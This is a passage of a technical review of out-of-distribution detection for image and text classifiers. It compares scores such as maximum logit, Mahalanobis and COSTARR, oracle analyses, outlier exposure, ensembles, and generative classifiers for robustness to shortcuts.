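The follow-up's remedy, teacher-guided training, tries to keep the missing directions in the classifier, so that no second network has to run when the system is in use. It works as follows:

1. A frozen DINOv2 model, the teacher, computes its features for each training picture.
2. The method removes from these features the directions in which the class means differ. What remains reflects mainly the variation within classes, such as style and image quality.
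3. The classifier, or student, learns the labels in the ordinary way. A small extra network must also predict the teacher's remaining features from the student's features.
4. After training, the teacher and the extra network are discarded.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_\text{CE} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_\text{dom})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\text{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $h(z)$ is the extra network's prediction and $u_\text{dom}$ is what remains of the teacher's features. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$.

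The table gives the FPR@95 that Yang and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, in percent, averaged over the eight datasets.

| Score | Unrelated pictures, before → after | Withheld classes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.3 → 42.2 | 73.0 → 66.7 |
| Energy | 52.7 → 41.7 | 73.9 → 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0 → 22.7 | 70.3 → 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 → 13.9 | 70.1 → 59.1 |

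The improvement for the Mahalanobis score is probably smaller than reported. Averaging the paper's results for the individual datasets gives a fall from 22.5% to 15.6% on unrelated pictures, which is about 60% of the reported gain, and from 68.4% to 63.2% on withheld classes, which is roughly half of it.

The effects also varied between datasets. The Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 for unrelated pictures fell from 12.7% to 0.7% on colon tissue and from 13.7% to 1.8% on satellite images. But on clothing, the softmax score's FPR@95 worsened from 19.7% to 53.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the features over more directions can weaken previously useful differences in confidence.

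The paper also claims that detection improves in proportion to the gain in effective rank, and plots this for five of the eight datasets. The plot omits yoga, where teacher guidance raised the effective rank from 4.5 to 47.0 but the Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 rose slightly, from 30.2% to 31.7%. Yoga was also the only dataset where classification accuracy fell noticeably, by four points. Accuracy rose by almost eight points on rocks and five on food, and detection improved on both, so better classification may explain some of the improvement in detection.

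When the student also started from DINOv2, the average for the Mahalanobis score improved only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The researchers think such a student has little to learn from a teacher that started out identical to it. The teacher's own features gave an FPR@95 of 1.1% on unrelated pictures and 81.2% on withheld classes. Teacher guidance gives the student only part of the teacher's advantage, and detecting new classes within a domain remains difficult with all the methods tested.

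### Evidence that collapse helps

Other researchers have linked collapse to better detection. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four sets of novel pictures. Layers with more collapse were better for detection, with a correlation of 0.77, but their features were less useful for learning new classes, with a correlation of −0.60. The proposed explanation is that tight clusters leave more empty space where a novel input can land. However, later layers also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of collapse.

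Their method tries to train one network whose features can be reused for new classes and which also detects novel inputs. A loss term pushes neighbouring features apart in the main part of the network, which keeps them varied enough to reuse. Extra layers before the output then make the features collapse, and detection uses the output of the whole network. *NECO* (2023) also bases its novelty score on the geometry of collapsed features.

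The two sides even disagree about what earlier work showed. Harun and colleagues cite a study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that rescaling features to equal length improves detection by producing collapse. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection and that the same rescaling partly repairs the damage.

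*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested the effect of tighter clusters more directly. It compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each picture's features towards the centre of its class. The penalty improved classification but lowered the average AUROC for detecting novel pictures from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference is small and comes from one small network on one training set. The novel pictures in the test also included house numbers, and the final detector had trained on other house numbers.

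These findings are compatible if the effect of tight clusters depends on where the network maps novel inputs. Tight clusters help detection when a novel picture falls between them or in a direction that familiar pictures don't use, and hurt it when the picture falls inside one. Harun and colleagues used a varied training set, so their result does not show which case is more common for a classifier trained only on tissue.

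## ImageNet classifiers faced with new classes

Training a network only on tissue does little to teach it what sets tissue apart from other pictures. Li and colleagues doubt that training on ImageNet solves this, even though a network needs a wide range of features to separate 1,000 kinds of animal, vehicle, tool and food. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a 2025 ICML position paper, they argue that detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong thing, whatever the classifier's size and training set.

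A detector should estimate whether an input comes from outside the training classes. The maximum softmax probability instead measures how confident the network is in its choice of a known label, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. These scores can therefore flag a picture of a training class because it is hard to label or has unusual features, and miss a picture of a new class because it gets a confident label or has ordinary features.

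Li and colleagues first show this in classifiers with only two or three classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), reaching 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats in the two main directions of the features, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

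These networks had very little to learn, because cats were the only animal and any sign of an animal was enough to recognise a cat. A network trained on ImageNet has to make much finer distinctions, since ImageNet includes many breeds of dog.

### Splitting the error with an oracle

Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The novel pictures came from Textures, from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and from ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from the larger ImageNet collection that do not overlap with those 1,000.

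To find out how much of a detector's error comes from the features and how much from the score, they trained an "oracle" for each network and novel dataset. The oracle is a linear classifier that separates familiar from novel pictures using the network's last-layer features. They tested it on held-out pictures from the same sources. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows the novel pictures in advance.

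They also gave the Mahalanobis score some help. They computed the principal directions of the familiar and novel features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best AUROC, and measured the distance in those directions only. If $A$ is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score, its error splits into three parts:

$$1 - A = (1 - A_\text{oracle}) + (A_\text{chosen} - A) + (A_\text{oracle} - A_\text{chosen})$$

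They attribute the first part of the error to indistinguishable features, because even the oracle cannot separate these pictures. They attribute the second part to irrelevant features, which add variation to the distance without helping to detect the novel pictures. The third part is the remaining error. In an invented example, if the ordinary score is 0.75, the score with chosen directions is 0.87 and the oracle's score is 0.92, the three parts of the 0.25 error are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.05.

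Choosing the directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it almost closed the gap to the oracle. This supports Zhang and Ranganath's suggestion that a distance score fails partly because it adds up many differences unrelated to novelty.

However, the best directions depended on the novel pictures. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two existing methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are meant to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions using only familiar pictures. On the vision transformers, they gave little or no improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

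Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. Every detector therefore depends on some assumption about how novel inputs will differ from known ones. For a classifier-based score, the assumption is that they will differ in the features that separate the known classes.

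Familiar pictures alone can still help in choosing directions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) kept only the directions in which familiar features vary most, which improved many existing scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, choosing separate directions for each predicted class worked better. Their main experiments used smaller training sets than ImageNet, so the results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues. They do suggest that a detector can discard some irrelevant variation without knowing the novel pictures.

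### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and say that no feature-based method can avoid it. The experiment does not establish this, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer.

A linear classifier can fail on features that another method separates easily. Suppose the features of four equally common classes lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those of all novel pictures lie at (0, 0). Any weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC of 0.5, yet the distance from the origin separates the two groups perfectly. (This exact arrangement is impossible for features that come from a ReLU, which cannot be negative. A linear classifier can also detect lower overall activity in such features, so the real effect may be small.)

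The house-number results of Lee and colleagues suggested that earlier layers may also contain information that the last layer lacks. The oracle's error is at most a limit for linear scores computed from one layer of one network.

Garrepalli had already run a similar test in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022), using a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can draw curved boundaries. He trained networks on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and treated the rest as novel. He also trained some of the networks to reconstruct the picture from the features they used for classification. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit and of the better of two oracles.

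| Detector | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-10, labels and reconstruction | CIFAR-100, labels only | CIFAR-100, labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Oracle | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| Oracle, network also trained on the novel classes | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.822 | 0.857 |

Reconstruction gave the CIFAR-10 oracle much more information but hardly improved detection with the maximum logit. The features encoded the additional information, but the output reflected little of it.

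The last row shows how much of the oracle's "irreducible" error remains when the network is also trained on the novel classes. On CIFAR-100, this raised the oracle's AUROC only from 0.803 to 0.822, so most of the error cannot come from leaving those classes out of training. It probably comes from a weak network (about 56% accuracy on CIFAR-100) or the limits of the random forest. On CIFAR-10, training on the novel classes removed most of the error, so the choice of training classes did matter there.

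Garrepalli did not compare the random forest with a linear oracle, so his results do not show how much error the linear oracle of Li and colleagues adds. Both kinds of oracle learn from examples of the same novel classes or datasets they later have to detect, so the gap between an ordinary score and the oracle overstates how much a better score could improve detection.

### Confident about new classes, unsure about familiar ones

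Scores computed from the output made many errors even with strong networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the three novel datasets. The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the maximum logit, the energy and the softmax entropy were also above 60%. A score with no information about novelty would have an FPR@95 of 95%. The table shows some of the results in percent.

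| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

Some of the errors involve images of familiar classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label to give them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and tested how well output scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

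Other errors occur when the classifier is confident about novel pictures. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, the output scores detected novelty about as well as chance. Stripes are presumably strong evidence for some ImageNet class, such as zebras, much as a few pixels were enough for the networks of Carter and colleagues to classify an image.

Li and colleagues report the same problem in language. They used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which it did with 96% accuracy. The novel inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The FPR@95 was 95% to 96% on SNLI and 83% to 88% on QNLI. (These are the figures in the paper's table. Its text gives a higher value for QNLI.)

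The SNLI result is at chance, but it is weak evidence of a failure to detect novelty. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its sentence pairs belong to familiar classes and only the kind of text differs. A model that classifies them correctly need not assign them low confidence. QNLI is the better example because it poses a different task.

### Missing familiar features

Output scores still do better than chance on most new classes. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the maximum logit works mainly because a novel picture lacks features that the network learned in training, so the score does not need to detect anything new in the picture.

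Many of the features that contribute to a logit respond to a pattern such as a wheel or a beak. An object from a new class contains fewer of the patterns that raise the logit of any known class, so fewer of these features become active and even the largest logit tends to be low. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures of the other four classes activated about six.

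To check that the missing features belong to the object rather than the background, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and treated seven others as novel. Using the object outlines that came with their pictures, they replaced each familiar object with a heavily blurred version, left the background unchanged, and recorded which features changed. A feature responds to the object's presence if blurring weakened it, and to the object's absence if blurring strengthened it.

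They then compared each novel picture's highest logit with the average for familiar pictures of that class. If the network responded to what was new, the new object should activate features that count against the class. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, these features reduced the logit by only 0.1. Missing features that count in favour of the class reduced it by 6.2, and features that respond to the object's absence reduced it by another 1.1. Across all 857 novel pictures, missing features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

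The score fails on the novel pictures with the highest logits, and the same measurement shows that these pictures activated the object features supporting the class more strongly than an average familiar picture did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network mistakes a new class for a very similar known one with high confidence.

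Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis score, because the maximum logit uses only the features relevant to a particular class. The table gives the AUROC. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how closely the novel classes resemble the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
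|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The prediction held, but other explanations fit these results equally well, including Li and colleagues' explanation based on irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis score also depends heavily on technical details. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite later work in which scaling the features to equal length removed much of the score's weakness on ImageNet. The score did about as well as the softmax on the withheld classes of the medical and satellite datasets.

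The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make a picture look novel. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. One would expect a drop from almost any score that depends on the object, so this result is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The third prediction has more practical value. If novelty shows up as missing features, more specific features should make it easier to detect. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then tested both on the remaining ten. They took the maximum logit over the original ten classes only. Training on the additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The second network also had far more training images, which may account for part of the gain.

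The hypothesis also implies that when a picture contains both a familiar object and a new one, the familiar object can raise the logit enough to hide the new one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also propose training a detector for interesting image content of any kind. If it detected something where few learned features were active, that would suggest a new object.

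### Features that the predicted class ignores

A novel picture can also activate learned features in an unusual combination. The maximum logit may miss this because each class gives many features a weight close to zero. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this the attenuation hypothesis. Small weights help to classify familiar pictures, because a class should ignore features that matter only for other classes. But they also discard information that could reveal a novel picture.

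Their score uses the features both before and after weighting. Let $f(x)$ be the features and $w_m$ the weights of the predicted class $m$. Multiplying them number by number gives the weighted features $h_m(x) = f(x) \odot w_m$, whose sum is the logit, apart from the offset. The list $c_m(x)$ contains all the numbers in $f(x)$ followed by those in $h_m(x)$, and $\mu_m$ is its average over correctly classified training pictures of the class. The score is

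$$S(x) = \lambda_m(x) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(c_m(x), \mu_m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_m(x)$ is the logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high value means familiar.

For example, suppose a class has weights of 1 and 0.1 on two features, and its familiar pictures have average features of (3, 0.5). A novel picture with features (2.8, 4) gets a logit of 3.2, slightly above the familiar average of 3.05. Its weighted features also have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the weighted familiar average. Without the weights, the similarity is only 0.70, because the second feature is unusually active.

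Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class, comparing familiar pictures with the novel pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the familiar pictures and 8.14 for the novel ones, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. They report significant improvements over earlier methods with five kinds of network trained on ImageNet, and found that both sets of features contributed.

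The two hypotheses are compatible because the familiarity hypothesis describes what the maximum logit responds to, while the attenuation hypothesis describes what it leaves out. Both concern features the network already has, so neither gives a way to detect a property that no feature measures.

Rabinowitz and colleagues weaken one argument for the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer cite several studies in which novel pictures had smaller feature vectors than familiar ones. But PostMax, the best earlier method in the COSTARR comparison, relies on novel pictures having larger feature vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the size varies between networks and between classes, with no consistent pattern.

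### Better classifiers are often better detectors

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that networks that classify known classes more accurately also tend to detect new ones better. One might expect the reverse if training on known classes gave a network the wrong information for detecting new ones. On small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC for new ones was 0.95. Across different designs of ImageNet network, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among five ResNets of different depths, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of new class.

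They then used this correlation to improve detection by training an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied alterations of the training pictures and slightly softened labels. With the maximum logit as the score, this classifier matched or beat the best specialised methods and set new records on four of six benchmarks.

Vaze and colleagues attribute the correlation to calibration. With unlimited data, training with cross-entropy produces probabilities that match how often the classifier is right, so a better classifier should estimate its chance of error more accurately. This argument applies only to familiar inputs. Even a perfect model of $p(y \mid x)$ can give an airplane and a cat the same class probabilities, as in the earlier invented example.

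Humblot-Renaux and colleagues probably identified part of the reason for the correlation. Scores often fail to separate misclassified familiar pictures from novel ones, and a more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer familiar pictures. Better features could explain the rest. A network needs more specific features to separate more breeds of dog, and the experiment with 80 additional classes suggests that such features help.

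More recent work shows that accuracy does not reliably predict how well a network detects novel inputs when the training method changes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl et al., 2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet with different methods, using 21 detectors and eight sets of novel pictures. The overall rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. The table gives averages over all detectors and novel sets, with accuracy and FPR@95 in percent.

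| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, worst case | 54.6 | 0.706 | 73.2 |
| Original ResNet method | 76.2 | 0.891 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 0.897 | 40.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 0.841 | 52.9 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 0.797 | 58.9 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 0.743 | 62.9 |

Detection improved with accuracy up to the level reached by the original training method, then tended to get worse as accuracy rose further. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered versions of one picture, while MixUp blends two different pictures and their labels. The two networks were equally accurate, but MixUp's FPR@95 was 12 points higher. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with several other techniques. Krumpl and colleagues found that the features of the MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 networks were more compressed than those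 of the original network, but they did not show that compression caused the decline.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vaze and colleagues compared ResNets of different depths, and the deeper networks were both more accurate and better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the training, which can raise accuracy while altering the confidences and distances that a detector uses. Their averages also include results on handwritten digits and artificial patterns, so they do not measure only how well the networks detect new kinds of object.

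Krumpl and colleagues also report that, for the network with the original training, every detector separated novel pictures from misclassified familiar ones better than chance. So the detectors did more than find classification errors, a better result than Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got with networks trained on noisy labels.

The best detector depended on the training method, and this interaction explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the detector or the network explained alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar dependence when they varied the training method, the type of network and the number of classes. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between classes were best for new classes close to the known ones, while scores based on distances and angles were more competitive for less similar inputs. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best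 scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the familiar features could reconstruct an input's features.

They then tried to use the geometry of a network's training features, including its degree of neural collapse, to predict which scores would suit that network. They fitted the prediction on one convolutional design and applied it to another. The resulting shortlist of scores came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single score used everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlist because they judged it by its best member. A user without novel pictures to test on would still have to choose a score from it.

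### Training with examples of novelty

Outlier exposure gives the classifier some novel pictures during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_\text{familiar} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_\text{outlier}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is lowest when the network gives every known class the same probability on the outliers.

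Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using another collection of everyday pictures as outliers. It improved detection on most of the novel datasets, including CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outliers.

The network also became less accurate on new CIFAR-10 pictures, and its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as blurred pictures or photographs from other collections, fell by more than 10%. A network that has learned to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar picture may be equally unsure about a familiar animal in an unfamiliar photograph. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the user prefers a correct label or a warning in such cases.

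Another option is to add an "other" class, so that the network can directly classify a picture as belonging to none of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

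This is a severe test, since two classes can hardly represent everything else. A larger and more varied "other" class should work better, but its success would still depend on how well someone had anticipated the new inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which may encounter something unlike any previous surprise.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble offers a different signal, because several networks trained on the same data may disagree about a picture that none of them has learned to classify. The uncertainty in their average prediction $\bar p$ splits into two parts:

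$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + D$$

Here $H$ is the entropy and $p_i$ is the prediction of network $i$. The first term on the right is high when each network spreads its probability over several classes, for instance because the picture is ambiguous. The second term, $D$, measures the disagreement between networks and is usually called epistemic uncertainty. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99, the total is 0.69, of which 0.64 is disagreement. If both networks give each of the two classes 0.5, the total is again 0.69 but the disagreement is zero.

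Disagreement among plausible models is in principle a better sign of novelty than overall uncertainty, because it excludes pictures that are merely ambiguous. Li and colleagues object that it still measures uncertainty about which known label to give. With more training data from the known classes, the models converge and their disagreement disappears, even though novel inputs are as common as before.

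They illustrated this with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, fitted to the features of a frozen ResNet-18. They approximated the range of plausible weights for this last layer. As the training data grew, the range shrank and detection got worse, until it approached that of a single classifier.

This experiment did not include an ensemble of separately trained networks, which could differ in their features as well as in their last layers. The theoretical argument also holds only if the familiar data determine the model completely. Familiar pictures give no information about directions in which their features never vary, so even with unlimited data, two models can make the same predictions for every familiar picture but different predictions for an airplane.

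In practice, separately trained networks may learn the same features. In the experiments of Teney and colleagues, all 32 ordinary networks relied on the digit in the collages, so their predictions would have differed little if one of the other images had been new. Dietterich and Guyer expect ensembles to bring substantial gains only if their members learn different features.

### Larger models and more data

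Scale helped more consistently in these experiments. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the softmax score generally detected novel inputs better in those with higher ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, this relationship was less regular above about 75% accuracy, where the choice of pretraining data mattered more.

The largest model in the oracle experiment was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained without labels on a huge set of internet images. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle's error was still more than 5% (an AUROC below 0.95), and this error shrank only slowly as models grew. The best of six ordinary scores did clearly worse than the oracle. Choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of that gap, so irrelevant features were still a problem even at this scale.

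These results support the claim that scale has not solved the problem, but they do not show that it cannot. The remaining error is limited evidence for the same reasons as before: the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer. The maximum logit's FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD also fell from 80% with the ResNet-50 to 45% with the largest model.

Such comparisons can be misleading if a network has already trained on the supposedly new classes. The classes in ImageNet-OOD come from the larger ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues saw a jump in detection for networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no change in accuracy on the 1,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues found that their vision transformer, which had also trained on some of the new classes, detected new classes better than its accuracy would suggest.

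## Whether models trained on the whole input avoid the problem

If training only to separate classes causes these problems, a model that has to account for every pixel or word might avoid them. Researchers have tried such models both for classifying without shortcuts and for detecting novel inputs. The two uses need separate tests because a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

### Classifying with a generative model

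Li, Kumar and Pathak train a model of $p(x \mid y)$ and choose the class with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. For pictures they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise:

1. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the picture $x$, which gives a noisy picture $x_t$. The number $t$ sets the amount of noise.
2. Give the model $x_t$ together with a candidate class $y$, and let it estimate the noise.
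3. Average the squared error over many random draws. The negative of this average stands in for the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|^2$$

4. Repeat this for every class and choose the one with the smallest error.

Classifying one picture with two classes and 100 draws for each takes 200 runs of the network, which the researchers call impractically many. For text they use a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. They put a label marker at the start of the text and choose the label that makes the whole text most probable.

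They compared this with discriminative networks on five tasks: Waterbirds, blond hair, CivilComments, Camelyon and FMoW. In Camelyon, the networks classify tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training pictures. In FMoW, they classify satellite images from a later period than the training images. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Shifted" means accuracy on the worst group, the new hospital, or the worst region in the later period. "Best remedy" is the best of three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

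| Task | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Generative, average | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

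The generative classifier had the best shifted accuracy on every task, though it barely beat the best remedy on the blond hair task. On CivilComments, the gain came with a loss of almost eleven points in average accuracy.

Ordinary training reached only 32.2% on Waterbirds because the discriminative networks started from random weights and were given no information about the shortcut. The pretrained network of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.9%, and retraining its last layer on balanced groups raised this to 92.9%. The generative classifier is therefore not the best known method for Waterbirds, but it has the advantage of needing no group labels.

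The diffusion model benefited somewhat from earlier training, because it works on pictures that a pretrained encoder has compressed. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced this encoder with a simple one based on principal components, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but accuracy on shifted data in Camelyon rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. About three fifths of the model's advantage on Waterbirds remained without the pretrained encoder.

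Model size is unlikely to explain the generative models' advantage. The diffusion model has 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one.

### Gradients that do not vanish

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the result to the training signal. In a discriminative network, examples that follow the shortcut soon have large margins and stop contributing to training. A generative model can always make a given text more probable, so the text's gradient does not fade. To check this explanation, the researchers measured the size of the gradient for each CivilComments example during training, with toxic comments that mention Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative network, the majority's gradient quickly vanished, while the minority's started high and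 then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly over training.

This measurement fits the explanation but doesn't show that the model learns core features from the persistent gradient. The gradient could equally come from learning spelling and grammar.

Another possible explanation is that modelling the text produces better features. The researchers tested this by moving the label marker to the end of the text, so that the network learns $p(x)$ from the words and $p(y \mid x)$ from the final marker. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% for an identical network trained only to predict the label. With the marker at the start, worst-group accuracy was 61.4%.

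This is a surprising difference, because both versions model the same joint probability:

$$\log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log p(x \mid y)$$

Two perfect models would give identical answers, so the difference must come from what an imperfect network learns first. With the marker at the end, predicting the label is a separate small task, which the network can still solve with a shortcut.

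### A case where the generative classifier can be calculated

Li, Kumar and Pathak studied the preference without deep networks, using data much like those in the worked linear example. The noise features are the same, and a shortcut of size $B$ again agrees with the label in 90% of examples. But the core feature varies around the label with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15, though it still classifies nearly every example correctly.

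The discriminative classifier was logistic regression, which approaches the maximum-margin solution. The generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

With unlimited data, one can calculate what each feature adds to the logarithm of $p(x \mid +1)/p(x \mid -1)$. A feature with class means $\pm m$ and variance $v$ adds $2mx/v$. For a typical positive example, the core feature adds $2/0.0225 \approx 89$. The shortcut has class means of $\pm 0.8B$ and a variance of $0.36B^2$, so it adds

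$$\frac{2 \times 0.8B \times B}{0.36B^2} \approx 4.4$$

The size $B$ cancels out in LDA, so a larger shortcut has no more influence than a smaller one. In the maximum-margin solution, the shortcut's size was the main reason the classifier relied on it.

The experiments support this. Both methods had similar average accuracy, but LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression gave it considerable weight until it had thousands of examples.

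LDA lost its advantage when the core feature became less reliable. At $\sigma = 0.6$, it did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the exceptions. The calculation suggests that this is because LDA gives the shortcut too much weight. The core feature now adds only 5.6 to the log-odds, while the shortcut still adds 4.4. That is twice the correct amount, $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, because LDA fits a Gaussian to a feature that takes only two values. With unlimited data, logistic regression would find the correct amount and classify 84% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 63% for LDA. Overall accuracy would be 97.5% for logistic regression and 96.2% for LDA.

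Further simulations used 32 training examples and varied the strength of the shortcut and the noise. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better in every respect because it had little noise to use for memorising the examples. When the noise was strong, LDA did better in every respect. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression had higher average accuracy, but LDA did better on the exceptions.

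### The opposite result in matched networks

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon, that LDA and logistic regression are a poor comparison because a formula gives the LDA weights directly, while logistic regression approaches its solution step by step. They also say that LDA benefits from assumptions that match the data exactly. This second objection is wrong for the data above, because the shortcut is not Gaussian within a class.

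They compared two small networks instead, with 17,410 and 18,440 weights. One was an ordinary discriminative network. The other, called MADE, predicts a mean and a variance for each input number from the numbers before it and the class, which gives

$$p(x \mid y) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

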